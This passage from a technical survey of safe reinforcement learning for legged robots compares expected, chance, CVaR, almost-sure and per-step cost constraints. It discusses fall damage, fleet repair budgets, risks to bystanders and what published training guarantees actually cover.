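Falls also vary widely in severity, even with the same robot and policy. In the simulations of Meng and colleagues, the peak contact force had a mean of 1,279 newtons and a standard deviation of 1,008. They attribute the spread to differences in height, posture and speed at the start of the fall. *Learning Arm-Assisted Fall Damage Reduction and Recovery for Legged Mobile Manipulators* (Ma, Farshidian and Hutter, 2023) simulated 2,560 falls of a 58-kilogram four-legged robot with an arm. With damped joints, the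 impulses on the body clustered around two values, one for falling straight down and one for falling sideways. With frozen joints, the distribution had a long, flat tail of severe impacts. Freezing and damping were the robot's existing emergency responses, so the choice between them can change how often a fall is severe.

A cost of 1 per fall does not reflect any of this. A cost based on peak force would reflect it better, but the robot in *SafeFall* has no contact force sensors, so on hardware someone would have to estimate that force.

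The evidence for padding is stronger than for any of the falling policies, because Wang and colleagues tested whether the real robot survived. They covered their humanoid with a material that is soft in normal use and stiffens on impact. The padded robot fell more than 30 times in a row without visible damage or loss of function. It also survived tumbling down a long staircase and dropping from a second-story platform. Measured with pressure-sensitive film on the robot's surface, the area under more than 10 megapascals of pressure shrank from 675 to 143 square centimeters. They have not yet tested how the material ages, and the robot's cameras remain exposed.

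### The case for budgeting repairs across a fleet

If a robot is cheap and easy to repair, limiting the average cost makes sense. Suppose the delivery robot's owner can replace a destroyed robot for $R$ points. The direct route then earns $89.1-0.01R$ per trip in the long run, which is more than 80 as long as $R$ is below 910, or roughly the income from ten deliveries. Below that price, avoiding the direct route would lose more income than it saves in replacement costs.

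The same calculation applies to falls. Expected repair cost per episode is the fall rate times the share of falls that break something times the average repair bill. Liao and colleagues built the Berkeley Humanoid for about 10,000 US dollars, and its most expensive motor costs 676 dollars. If the robot fell in 1% of episodes and 5% of falls broke that motor, replacing it would cost about 34 cents per episode. Digit, a full-size humanoid, is listed at 250,000 dollars. At the same rates, if every breakage required replacing the whole robot, the cost would be 125 dollars per episode.

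Repair can be quick as well as cheap. *ToddlerBot* (Shi, Wang et al., 2025) describes a 3.4-kilogram humanoid that costs less than 6,000 dollars and consists mostly of 3D-printed parts and standard motors. It survived up to seven falls before breaking, and a repair took 21 minutes of printing and 14 minutes of assembly. If it fell in 1% of 1,000 ten-second walks and broke on every seventh fall, repairs would take about 50 minutes in total, or 20 if the parts were printed in advance. A research group could easily accept that in exchange for a robot that learns faster.

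The number of breakages is easier to predict for a fleet than for a single robot. Suppose 100 robots each run 1,000 episodes with a breakage probability of 0.0005 per episode, and technicians repair every breakage. The company can expect 50 repairs and will usually see between 36 and 64. The owner of one robot can expect an average of 0.5 repairs, with a 61% chance of none, a 30% chance of one and a 9% chance of two or more.

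Insurance can give the owner of a single robot some of the cost predictability that a fleet owner has. Standard liability policies were not written for robot breakdowns, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026), but insurers have begun to adapt. 이 (2026) reports in *日서 ‘피지컬 AI 로봇 전용 보험’ 나온다…수리비·배상금 보장* that the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine & Nichido planned to start selling a policy for autonomous robots in November 2026, covering both repairs and compensation for harm to others. Because premiums reflect average damage, an insured owner, like a fleet owner, benefits from lowering that average.

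The fleet argument depends on breakages being roughly independent, and a shared policy can undermine this. If every robot receives a software update that handles wet floors badly, they may all fall in the same rainy week. The long-run average could still be within budget, but the company would run out of spare parts and working robots at the same time. Releasing an update to a few robots first would limit the damage.

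Fall protection strengthens the case for tolerating falls because it lowers the average repair bill per fall. If padding reduced the share of falls that break a robot from 50% to 5%, the same repair budget would pay for ten times as many falls. Training would then tend to produce more falls whenever a riskier gait earned more reward. Meng and colleagues say one benefit of their system is that researchers could try more aggressive control strategies without fear of wrecking the robot. That seems right for a robot in an empty laboratory.

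### Where repair costs stop being a guide

A rover on Mars cannot be replaced, and no technician can reach it. Moldovan and Abbeel tested their method on a Martian terrain exploration problem. An average over many hypothetical rovers is of little use to a mission that has only one. Its planners need the probability that this rover survives the whole mission, so they would have to work back from a survival target to a limit on the risk of each drive. A laboratory's only prototype is in a similar position if rebuilding it would take a year.

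A fleet is more likely than a single robot to injure someone. Suppose that robots fall in 1% of episodes and that one fall in 10,000 injures someone, which makes the chance of an injury one in a million per episode. A single robot that runs 1,000 episodes has a 0.1% chance of causing an injury. A company with 10,000 such robots can expect 10 injuries, and its chance of causing none is about 0.005%. Pooling makes the number of injuries more predictable, as it does for repairs, but it doesn't reduce the harm to each injured person.

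A company could put a price on injuries and include it in the expected cost. If each injury were priced at a million dollars and there were an average of one per million episodes, injuries would add one dollar per episode, and letting the robots hurry would appear worthwhile if it saved more than that. But the company and its customers would get the savings, while people near the robots would get hurt. Baumann and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about a self-driving car. A policy can have a high average return if half of its journeys are very fast and the other half end in a crash, but the high average does not help the passengers who crash.

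Protecting the robot does not necessarily protect bystanders. The three falling policies for the G1 rely on the robot's own joint and motion sensors, so they cannot detect a child and fall the other way. Padding may help people somewhat. When the arm of Wang and colleagues' robot struck a punching bag, padding reduced the maximum pressure from 19.4 to 8.0 megapascals, but the researchers did not compare these pressures with an injury threshold. Padding also probably reduces repair costs by a larger proportion than it reduces pressure. If a repair budget then allowed ten times as many falls, the total risk to bystanders could rise even if each fall were less than half as dangerous to them.

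Falls matter more as humanoids leave their enclosures. Liao and colleagues warn that the powerful motors of full-size humanoids can severely injure people nearby. In September 2026, Agility Robotics, the maker of Digit, unveiled a humanoid designed to work safely close to people, which Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) called a milestone for the industry. A warehouse using such robots could reasonably keep an average budget for repairs, but it should set a separate, much stricter limit on falls near people, so that savings on repairs can never allow more of these falls.

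## Per-episode, chance, tail and almost-sure constraints

A warehouse could set its stricter limit on falls near people by choosing a smaller average budget. It could also limit the share of walks that go wrong, limit the cost of the worst walks, or apply the limit to every walk.

### Five limits on the same three policies

Let $X$ again be the total cost of one episode. A per-episode budget caps $X$ itself instead of its average. Because episodes are random, a constraint on the policy must also specify how often the cap has to hold. A chance constraint lets a small fraction $\delta$ of episodes exceed the cap, while an almost-sure constraint requires it to hold with probability one. A CVaR constraint limits the average cost of the worst episodes, for example the worst 10%. A state-wise constraint limits the cost $c_t$ of every step instead of the total.

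The table applies these limits to policies A, B and C from earlier, with a budget of 10.

| Constraint | Requirement | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | $\mathbb{E}[X]\le 10$ | 10, passes | 10, passes | 10, passes |
| Chance | $P(X>10)\le 5\%$ | 0%, passes | 10%, fails | 0.1%, passes |
| CVaR | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{10\%}(X)\le 10$ | 10, passes | 100, fails | 100, fails |
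| Almost-sure budget | $P(X\le 10)=1$ | 100%, passes | 90%, fails | 99.9%, fails |
| State-wise ban on violations | $P(c_t=0\text{ for all }t)=1$ | 0%, fails | 90%, fails | 99.9%, fails |

Only policy A always stays within the per-episode budget. Policies A and C both satisfy the chance constraint, which limits how often episodes go over budget but not by how much. If C's rare accident cost a million instead of 10,000, C would still satisfy the constraint, with a mean cost of 1,000.

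CVaR does take severity into account, but over the worst 10% of episodes it gives B and C the same value. C's worst 10% consists of the 0.1% of episodes that cost 10,000 and another 9.9% that cost nothing, so the average is 100. When costs are never negative, the worst tenth can average at most ten times the overall mean, and both policies reach that maximum. Over the worst 1% of episodes, CVaR is 100 for B and 1,000 for C.

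A policy that meets the CVaR limit also meets the expected limit, since the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes is at least the average cost of all episodes. It also exceeds the budget in fewer than 10% of episodes, because otherwise every episode in the worst tenth would cost more than 10, and their average would exceed the limit. A policy that meets the chance constraint may still violate both the CVaR limit and the expected limit.

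The state-wise ban rules out even policy A, which tilts too far for ten steps in every walk. But a state-wise limit can be above zero, as with the gearbox maker's cap on repeated torque peaks.

### Names that mislead

Some common names for these constraints are misleading. Zhang and colleagues call a limit on expected cumulative cost an "Episodic Constraint" because the cost is summed over an episode. The threshold applies to the average of those sums, so a single episode can exceed it.

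Their "Instantaneous Constraint" also limits an expectation. It requires $\mathbb{E}[c_t\mid s_t]\le\epsilon$ at every step, where the average is over the policy's random choice of action. With a cost of 1 per violation and $\epsilon=0.01$, the robot may have up to a 1% chance of a violation at each step. If the chance were 1% at all 500 steps, 99.3% of its walks would contain at least one violation.

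The meaning of CVaR also varies between papers. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* uses the term for a limit on the expected excess over the budget, $\mathbb{E}[\max(X-d,0)]$, which is averaged over all episodes, not just the worst ones. This expected excess is 0 for policy A, 9 for B and 9.99 for C, so all three policies would satisfy a limit of 10.

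The survey by Wachi and colleagues sorts seven common formulations into two families. One limits averages or the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and the other sets requirements that must hold with probability one. Within each family, the most general form is a limit on each step with a threshold that can change over time. For example, an almost-sure budget of 25 unsafe steps is equivalent to requiring that each step's cost not exceed what remains of the 25. Expected budgets can be rewritten similarly, but the threshold is then the average remaining budget, which depends on the policy, so an engineer cannot write down the thresholds before training.

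### When an expected limit bounds the chance of failure

A limit on expected cost is identical to a chance constraint if the only cost is an undiscounted 1 for a failure that ends the episode, as in the earlier examples of falls and breakages.

When unsafe steps do not end the episode, the expected limit is stricter than the chance constraint. Let $U_t$ be 1 if step $t$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise. An episode with any unsafe steps has at least one, so

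$$P(\text{any unsafe step})\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t U_t\Bigr].$$

The probability that a walk contains any unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. Ono and colleagues (2015) used this union bound to replace a chance constraint with a sum over steps. With an undiscounted budget of 0.01 expected unsafe steps per walk, at most 1% of walks can contain any. But a long violation counts once for each step it lasts. If every stumble lasts 30 steps, the budget allows a stumble in at most one in 3,000 walks, rather than one in 100.

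*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) states the same condition as a share of time. For a 1% limit over 500 steps, the robot has to be safe on 99.998% of its steps on average. The paper's proof that some policy can meet this condition assumes that one exists with a failure rate of at most one in 50,000 walks. That assumption is sufficient but not necessary, since a policy that fails on 1% of walks could also meet the condition if each failed walk had only one unsafe step.

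An algorithm can also work with the chance constraint directly. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that the constraint's gradient has an explicit formula but that estimates of it are very noisy. Each episode of 500 commands yields a single result, safe or unsafe, which doesn't show which commands were responsible. If 1% of episodes fail, 82% of 20-episode batches contain no failures.

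Their compromise scores overlapping windows of several steps, where a window is safe only if every step in it is safe. One-step windows give the union bound, and a single window as long as the episode gives the chance constraint. Intermediate lengths give feedback more often than once per episode, but the resulting guarantee can be stricter than either extreme. For example, a 30-step stumble in the middle of a 500-step walk makes 30 windows unsafe if each is one step long, but 129 if each is 100 steps long. In practice, their algorithm avoids this strictness by using the windows only to shape the reward and adjusting the multiplier according to whether whole episodes were safe.

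### The discount correction

The union bound needs an undiscounted sum, while most training algorithms use a discounted one. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much this weakens the guarantee. Suppose that an episode has $n$ steps and the engineer wants at most a fraction $\delta$ of episodes to contain an unsafe step. The method spreads this allowance evenly, giving each step $\delta/n$, and requires

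$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t U_t\Bigr]\;\le\;\frac{\delta}{n}\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t.$$

With $\gamma=1$, this is exactly the budget from the union bound. With a smaller $\gamma$, the derivation takes three steps:

1. By the union bound, the probability of any unsafe step is at most the expected undiscounted count.
2. Every weight $\gamma^t$ is at least as large as the last one, $\gamma^{n-1}$. The undiscounted count is therefore at most the discounted count divided by $\gamma^{n-1}$.
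3. The constraint limits the discounted count, and substituting that limit gives

$$P(\text{any unsafe step})\;\le\;\delta\,\kappa,\qquad \kappa=\frac{1-\gamma^{n}}{n(1-\gamma)\gamma^{n-1}}.$$

For 500 steps, $\kappa$ is about 30 at $\gamma=0.99$, so an intended limit of 1% becomes a bound of about 30%. At $\gamma=0.999$, $\kappa$ is about 1.3 and the bound is about 1.3%.

A robot can actually be unsafe in 30% of walks and still meet the discounted constraint at $\gamma=0.99$, if the only unsafe step in each of those walks is the last one. If the only unsafe step were the first one, the same constraint would allow this in just 0.2% of walks.

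The engineer can restore the 1% guarantee by dividing the per-step allowance by $\kappa$, which makes the discounted budget $\delta\gamma^{n-1}$, or about 0.000066. This makes the limit much stricter for early violations, which the robot could commit in only 0.0066% of walks.

No such correction covers the whole run of a robot that walks indefinitely. Paternain and colleagues prove that a limit on discounted cumulative cost can guarantee safety up to a chosen time, but the required budget shrinks as that time grows. At $\gamma=0.99$, extending the guarantee from 500 steps to 1,000 requires a budget about 150 times smaller.

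Mestres and colleagues trained humanoid policies with $\gamma=0.99$, 500-step episodes and $\delta=0.1$. With these values, the formula gives an upper bound of about 3 on the probability, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. They acknowledge that their policies were safer than their guarantees implied, and report that a discount factor below 1 worked better in practice.

They had also derived a gradient for the chance constraint itself, but its all-or-nothing signal tended to stall learning, possibly because it was so sparse, so they trained on the sum over steps instead. To give the algorithm more feedback, they made the cost rise gradually as the robot approached the edge of the safe region. The graded cost is never lower than the original, so the bound still applies.

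### Adding the remaining budget to the state

The earlier two-action example showed that a machine must remember past damage to make full use of an almost-sure budget. Castellano and colleagues provide that memory by adding the remaining budget to the state.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, turn this idea into a wrapper around the simulator, so that an ordinary learning algorithm can run inside it. For the walking robot, it would work as follows:

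1. The episode starts with a remaining budget of $z_0=d$, say 25 unsafe steps.
2. After each step, the program updates the budget by $z_{t+1}=(z_t-c_t)/\gamma$. Without a discount, it just subtracts the cost, so a 20-step stumble leaves 5.
3. The network receives $z_t$ along with the joint angles and body tilt. It can learn to walk quickly with 25 steps left and carefully with 5.
4. While $z_t$ is at least 0, the robot earns its normal reward. Once it falls below 0, the robot receives a fixed penalty at every step instead.

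Dividing by $\gamma$ expresses the remaining budget in terms of costs at the current step. At $\gamma=0.99$, a budget of 10 grows to about 27 after 100 steps without a violation, because later violations count for less. Discounting later violations makes little sense for physical damage, and Sootla and colleagues used a safety discount of 1 in all their *Sauté RL* experiments.

They also tested the policy without the added state. In a double-pendulum task, it became too cautious, left much of its budget unused and performed considerably worse. In a single-pendulum task, it did nearly as well as before. The single-pendulum episodes all started from almost the same position, so the remaining budget at any given time was similar across episodes and the policy did not need to observe it.

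Because the budget is now an input, the owner can also change it without retraining. Sootla and colleagues trained one set of policies with starting budgets drawn at random from 5 to 100, and these worked well with budgets of 40 and 80. If the gearbox had worn faster than planned, the owner could start each walk with a smaller budget, as long as the training had covered it.

Knowing the remaining budget does not by itself tell a robot which actions it can afford. Castellano and colleagues therefore calculate the smallest budget, $k_*(s,a)$, with which the machine can take action $a$ in state $s$ and still be certain of staying within its limit:

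$$k_*(s,a)=\max_{s'\text{ possible}}\Bigl[\text{damage}(s,a,s')+\min_{a'}k_*(s',a')\Bigr].$$

The formula uses the worst possible next state and the action from there that needs the least budget. If the worst outcome of stepping onto gravel is 8 unsafe steps, a robot with 5 left in its budget must go around. The method in *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) learns from recorded data and similarly restricts the robot to combinations of state and remaining budget from which it can stay safe.

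Calculating $k_*$ requires knowing which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. Finding the possible outcomes takes less data than estimating their probabilities, unless some are very rare. With 100 states and four actions, about 1,400 trials of each action in each state are enough to observe every possible outcome with 95% confidence, if each has a probability of at least 1%. If the rarest has a probability of one in a million, the number rises to about 14 million.

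### What a finite penalty leaves open

In theory, *Sauté RL* imposes an infinite penalty for exceeding the budget, so any policy with a finite score stays within budget with probability one. But a policy that exceeds its budget once in a million episodes then gets the same score as one that always does, so the score can't steer the algorithm toward the first. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) makes a related criticism, calling the almost-sure constraint problematic for dynamic programming, the step-by-step calculation of values on which most reinforcement learning relies.

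Sootla and colleagues therefore use a large finite penalty. They prove that the best achievable score approaches that of the infinite-penalty problem as the penalty grows, but no finite value guarantees the constraint. Suppose a fast gait earns 1 more than a slow one and exceeding the budget incurs a total penalty of 200. The fast gait then has the better average score whenever it goes over budget in fewer than one episode in 200.

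In practice, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget in the double-pendulum task, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 produced more of them. The paper attributes this to numerical problems, since the normal cost of a step was between 0 and 1.

They describe several of their trained policies as safe with probability one, but they tested 100 episodes from each of five training runs. A policy that exceeded its budget once in 1,000 episodes on average would have a 61% chance of staying within budget in all 500.

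Jiang and colleagues give a more exact account of what a finite penalty achieves. In one version of their method, the penalty is a multiple $\lambda$ of the amount by which the episode exceeds its budget. Training to optimality then limits the expected excess to at most

$$\frac{\text{best reward with no limit}-\text{best reward under the strict limit}}{\lambda}.$$

If the strict limit reduces reward by 5 units and $\lambda$ is 100, the expected excess is at most 0.05. A policy with one accident of cost 10,000 in every 200,000 episodes would satisfy this bound. It is far safer than C, but it doesn't satisfy an almost-sure constraint.

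### Training on the worst episodes

CVaR methods also allow some episodes to exceed the budget, but they set the limit on the average of the worst ones. For the worst fraction $q$ of episodes,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(X)=\min_{\nu}\Bigl\{\nu+\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(X-\nu,0)\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

The number $\nu$ is a cutoff between ordinary and bad episodes. Suppose ten walks cost 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 10, 20 and 60. The worst 20% are the last two, which average 40. With a cutoff of 10, the excesses are 10 and 50, so the average excess over all ten walks is 6. The formula gives $10+6/0.2=40$, while a cutoff of 0 would give 50.

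This form suits Lagrangian training because the program can estimate the expectation from sampled episodes. Chow and colleagues (2017) developed the approach. Training repeats three adjustments:

- It moves the cutoff toward the value that minimizes the formula.
- It changes the policy to earn more reward, minus $\lambda/q$ times each episode's excess over the cutoff. Episodes below the cutoff incur no penalty.
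- It raises $\lambda$ if the estimated CVaR is above the budget and lowers it if the estimate is below.

The penalty depends on whether the episode's total has passed the cutoff, so Chow and colleagues also add a running quantity to the state.

Under the ordinary expected limit, a walk that costs 5 instead of 0 uses up budget. With CVaR, the extra cost matters only if the walk is among the worst, so training concentrates on severe stumbles. But most episodes then provide little information about the constraint, since only two in a batch of 20 belong to the worst 10%. Most batches from policy C would contain no accident, and in those batches the estimated CVaR, like the measured mean, would be 0.

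Yang and colleagues (2021) took a different route in WCSAC, which adapts soft actor-critic, a common algorithm that reuses past experience. Instead of waiting for bad episodes, it learns a cost value function that predicts both the mean and the variance of future cost. It then treats future cost as normally distributed, which gives CVaR directly. For the worst 10%,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{10\%}\approx\text{mean}+1.755\times\text{standard deviation}.$$

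The Lagrange multiplier rises when this prediction exceeds the budget. Two actions with the same expected cost now receive different penalties if one has a more variable cost, and every step contributes to the estimate.

However, costs from falls and collisions are rarely close to normal. The formula gives about 63 for policy B, which has a standard deviation of 30, and about 565 for policy C, which has a standard deviation of 316. The true value is 100 for both. A value function that learns quantiles of the cost doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it can't predict rare accidents unless its training data includes them.

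CVaR is also a poor substitute for an almost-sure limit. When Sootla and colleagues used it this way, a significant number of episodes still exceeded the budget.

### When no policy can meet a strict limit

The main difficulty with almost-sure constraints is that they may have no solution. Suppose a simulator pushes the robot at random, with forces drawn from a normal distribution. Very large forces are then extremely unlikely but still possible, so every policy has some chance of falling. The same problem appears in Castellano and colleagues' formula for $k_*$, which covers every possible outcome, however rare. The policy's own exploration can also cause the problem, because commands drawn from a normal distribution can take any value.

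A robot can also run out of safe options partway through an episode. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a state in which the permitted cost is 0.1 but every available action costs 0.5. To rule this out, they assume the optimal policy always stays below the limit by some margin. They also give the agent an emergency stop, which returns it to its starting state before it can violate the limit. Because the agent doesn't know the cost function in advance, their guarantee holds only with high probability.

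An emergency stop is reasonable for a wheeled robot that can brake and wait for a technician. A humanoid with one foot in the air has no equivalent, because freezing its joints would make it fall.

One remedy is to define which disturbances the robot must withstand. An engineer might require that it never fall when the push is below 50 newton-seconds and the slope is below 10 degrees. Within that set, an almost-sure guarantee is possible and testable. The guarantee doesn't cover disturbances outside the set, so the engineer still needs to estimate how often they occur. If they occur in one walk in 10,000, the robot falls in at most one walk in 10,000, which is effectively a chance constraint.

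Another remedy is to use a chance constraint from the start. The allowed probability can come from the earlier survival calculation for the robot's working life. Requiring a probability of zero would protect people no better, because no robot can meet that requirement, though accepting a nonzero probability can feel uncomfortable when the failure could hurt someone.

### A budget of zero

A constraint on expected cost can express a strict ban. If costs are never negative and the expected cost is zero, each episode has zero cost with probability one. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) uses this fact to apply standard methods to catastrophic failures. It considers positive budgets appropriate for wear and energy use, but sees no meaningful "acceptable" amount of catastrophic failure.

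Setting $d=0$ makes training harder. Measured cost is never negative, so the Lagrange multiplier can rise but never fall. Slater's condition also fails, because no policy can have a mean cost strictly below zero. Zhang and colleagues found that with a budget near zero, the robot often either stops improving at its task or still incurs some cost.

CPO has a different problem. In an example from Wagner and colleagues, a machine can reach its reward only through a state in which one of two actions is unsafe. The best policy enters that state and takes the safe action. But CPO reduces cost as fast as possible, partly by entering the state less often. It never increases the probability of entering, so it can't reach the best policy. Similarly, a robot that stumbled on stairs could learn to avoid them instead of learning to climb them.

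*SB-TRPO* requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available near the current policy, which leaves room to improve task performance. For finite models and an idealized version of the update, Wagner and colleagues prove that expected cost approaches its lowest achievable value and that reward approaches the best possible at that cost. The method can therefore still aim for the lowest achievable expected cost when random pushes make zero cost unattainable. But expected cost is an average, so what remains could come from many small violations or a few severe ones.

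### What strict limits cost in reward

Wachi and colleagues observe in their survey that almost-sure constraints usually lower reward. An example from Jiang and colleagues shows why. A machine can choose among three routes with a budget of 4. Two of them earn 8 at a cost of 5, and the third earns 3 at a cost of 3. Under a strict per-episode budget, only the third is allowed, and the machine earns 3. Under an expected budget, it can take one of the higher-cost routes half the time and the third route the other half, which raises its average reward to 5.5.

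The loss is large because no route costs exactly 4. If a route earned 5.5 at a cost of 4, the strict limit would cause no loss. The strict policy in Castellano and colleagues' two-action example also earned as much on average as the best policy under the expected limit. When a strict limit causes a large loss, engineers may be able to recover some of it by giving the robot better intermediate options, such as a medium gait.

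Whether the remaining loss is worth accepting depends on the harm. If the cost in the three-route example is electricity and the battery has charge to spare, the loss is not worth accepting, as with the delivery robot's hilly route. But if a cost above 4 cracks a leg, the loss is worth accepting, because the expected budget allows a cracked leg on every second trip.

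## What a guarantee covers: one policy, a training run or an episode

The limits compared so far apply to one fixed policy. A robot that learns on its own hardware runs hundreds of policies before the final one, and any of them can damage it. Researchers may call a method safe because its final policy meets the budget or because every policy during training does, so the robot's owner needs to know which they mean.

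### Four claims called "safe"

| Claim | What it still allows |
|---|---|
| The final policy meets the mean budget | Any cost at all during training |
| Violations average out over training | Dangerous policies, if cautious ones make up for them |
| Every policy run during training meets the mean budget | Single episodes far over budget |
| Every training episode is within budget | Damage up to the budget in each episode |

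Lagrangian methods are meant to produce a final policy that meets the cost budget. Achiam and colleagues point out that earlier policies carry no guarantee, because the multiplier is still changing during training.

CPO has the more ambitious goal of satisfying the constraints with every policy run during training. The paper's abstract claims "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", but a later passage omits "near". The bound proved in the paper supports only near-satisfaction.

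### The bound on one CPO update

CPO's cost predictions rely on data from the old policy, so a new policy's true cost can exceed them. Achiam and colleagues limit this error in three steps:

1. They prove that the true expected cost exceeds the prediction by at most $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities. To define $\epsilon$, suppose the robot takes one action from the new policy and then follows the old one. The largest resulting change in expected future cost, over all states, is $\epsilon$.
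2. The trust region keeps a related measure of difference, the average KL divergence, below a chosen size $\eta$. The average difference in action probabilities is then at most $\sqrt{\eta/2}$.
3. The update accepts only policies with a predicted cost within $d$, which gives

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\;\le\;d+\frac{\sqrt{2\eta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and a typical $\eta$ of 0.01, the possible excess is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so for a budget of 25 the bound guarantees nothing unless $\epsilon$ is below about 0.05. Holding the excess to 1 with $\epsilon=1$ would require a trust region about two million times smaller, and the policy would hardly change between updates.

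The excess does not build up over many updates, because each update checks the predicted cost against $d$ again. Achiam and colleagues describe a stricter update that adds the worst-case error to the predicted cost before checking it against $d$. With that update, if the first policy met the budget, every later one would too. They chose the trust region instead because the stricter update would take very small steps when the discount factor is close to 1.

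Even the weaker bound is not guaranteed for the program that people run, which replaces the reward and cost predictions with linear approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. The program then tests the proposed update against estimates from a batch of episodes, while the proof uses exact expected values. As with the Lagrange multiplier, a batch with no accidents makes the whole budget look unused. The evidence for the practical version therefore comes from simulations, in which mean cost stayed close to the limit.

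### How cautious policies can cancel unsafe ones

Theoretical papers often judge a training run by its *regret*, a total of how far each policy fell short of the goal. For reward, the goal is what the best permitted policy would have earned. For cost, the simplest version over $K$ episodes is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(J_C(\pi_k)-d\bigr).$$

Suppose the budget is 25 and the robot alternates between a cautious policy with a mean cost of 0 and a reckless one with a mean cost of 50. Over 100 episodes, the cautious policy contributes $50\times(-25)$ and the reckless one $50\times25$, so the total is zero. By this measure the run meets the budget, although the robot spent half of it under a policy whose mean cost was twice the budget.

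A stricter measure counts only the excess:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\bigl(J_C(\pi_k)-d,\;0\bigr).$$

The same run now scores 1,250. The difference matters for Lagrangian training because the mean cost tends to swing above and below the limit. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller et al., 2024) proves that a modified Lagrangian method can keep the strict total growing more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average excess per episode shrinks toward zero.

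Even that result allows early damage. If the strict total grows as $10\sqrt{K}$, it reaches 1,000 after 10,000 episodes, an average excess of 0.1 per episode. But the whole 1,000 could come from 20 early episodes under policies with a mean cost of 75, and a robot that breaks in one of them can't complete the remaining episodes. Both measures also use each policy's expected cost, so a policy with rare, severe accidents adds nothing to the total if its mean is within budget.

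### What "with high probability" refers to

Some methods do guarantee that every policy run during training meets the mean budget, with high probability. It is easy to misread this as a statement about episodes. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, present a method in which the probability concerns the learning process. It works roughly as follows:

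1. The program draws many random models of how the robot's state responds to commands.
2. It considers only policies whose expected cost is within a slightly reduced budget in every one of these models.
3. Of these policies, it picks the one with the highest predicted reward that also takes the robot through enough poorly understood situations.
4. The robot runs that policy for an episode, and the program uses the data to correct the models. Training stops when no permitted policy would teach it enough.

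With enough random models, at least one is probably very close to the real robot. A policy that meets the reduced budget in every model also meets it in that one, and the reduction covers the remaining difference between that model and the robot.

The guarantee can fail if all the models are too inaccurate, or if noise in the data causes the program to correct them wrongly. Each has a probability of at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy in the run has an expected cost of at most $d$. With $\delta=0.05$, that probability is at least 90%.

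Even in a run where nothing goes wrong, the robot could use policy B throughout, with its one costly episode in ten. Vignola and colleagues say explicitly that their constraint doesn't keep each episode within budget.

The theorem also assumes that the engineer knows how far the initial model can be from the truth, and that at least one policy is safe, with a margin, under every possibility in that range. It can also require an enormous number of random models. If the robot's state has seven coordinates and a random model has a one in ten chance of being close enough in each, the chance of a match in all seven is one in ten million. A 95% chance of at least one match then takes about 30 million models.

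In practice, Vignola and colleagues used 30 models for simple simulated tasks. For a real remote-controlled race car, they used five neural networks and state that the theorems do not cover this version. The car had to reach a target behind a row of tires. Its cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and a budget of 15 allowed light contact. They first collected about seven minutes of driving (25,000 steps) with a policy that was already safe but slow to earn reward. Over 75 further episodes, the car earned more reward and its mean cost stayed within budget. A version that applied the limit only to the average prediction of the five networks had higher costs.

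The result is encouraging, but the published cost curve is an average over three training runs. If a collision incurred a cost of 40 in one run and there were no collisions in the other two, the average would be about 13, which is within budget.

### A bound for a whole training run

The method of Mestres and colleagues starts from an ordinary update by PPO, the policy-gradient method mentioned earlier. If the update satisfies a condition on predicted cost, the program keeps it. Otherwise, the program replaces it with the closest change that does. Let $V_t$ be the expected cost after $t$ updates minus the limit, so that a positive value is a violation. They prove that, with high probability,

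$$V_t\;\le\;(1-\alpha h)^t\,V_0+\bigl[1-(1-\alpha h)^t\bigr]\,\bar c$$

for every update in the run. Here $h$ is the step size and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the method must correct a violation. The margin $\bar c$ covers errors in the estimates, and it shrinks with more episodes per update and less systematic error. A run that starts within the limit never exceeds it by more than $\bar c$. If it starts outside, the excess decays toward $\bar c$. This is a claim about every policy in training, and again it concerns only expected values.

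The bound can be loose at the published settings. In the humanoid tasks, $\alpha h$ was 0.00001. Training the humanoid to squat took about 6,000 updates, after which the bound still allows 94% of the initial excess. For a drone, $\alpha h$ was 0.015, so the allowed excess halves every 46 updates.

The required number of episodes is even less feasible. The squatting policy has more than 160,000 adjustable weights. If each entry of the estimated cost gradient could be as large as 1, limiting the sampling error to 0.01 with a 95% guarantee over the whole run would require more than 80 billion episodes per update. The program actually used 4,096 simulated robots for about half a second each.

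Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that they did not meet the conditions on the number of episodes and the step size. They also had no tight estimate of the systematic error from PPO and the learned value functions. In the crawling task they tightened the height limit during training, while the proof assumes a fixed limit.

All the training took place in simulation, with the following results:

| Task | Safety rule | Compared with | Result |
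|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking | Body at least 0.67 m high, limited tilt, pressure centered within the feet's support area | PPO | Substantially fewer violations, similar final reward |
| Humanoid squatting | Body at least 0.4 m high | PPO, PPO with fixed penalties, Lagrangian PPO, CPO | Safer than CPO and Lagrangian PPO, about equal to the best fixed penalty |
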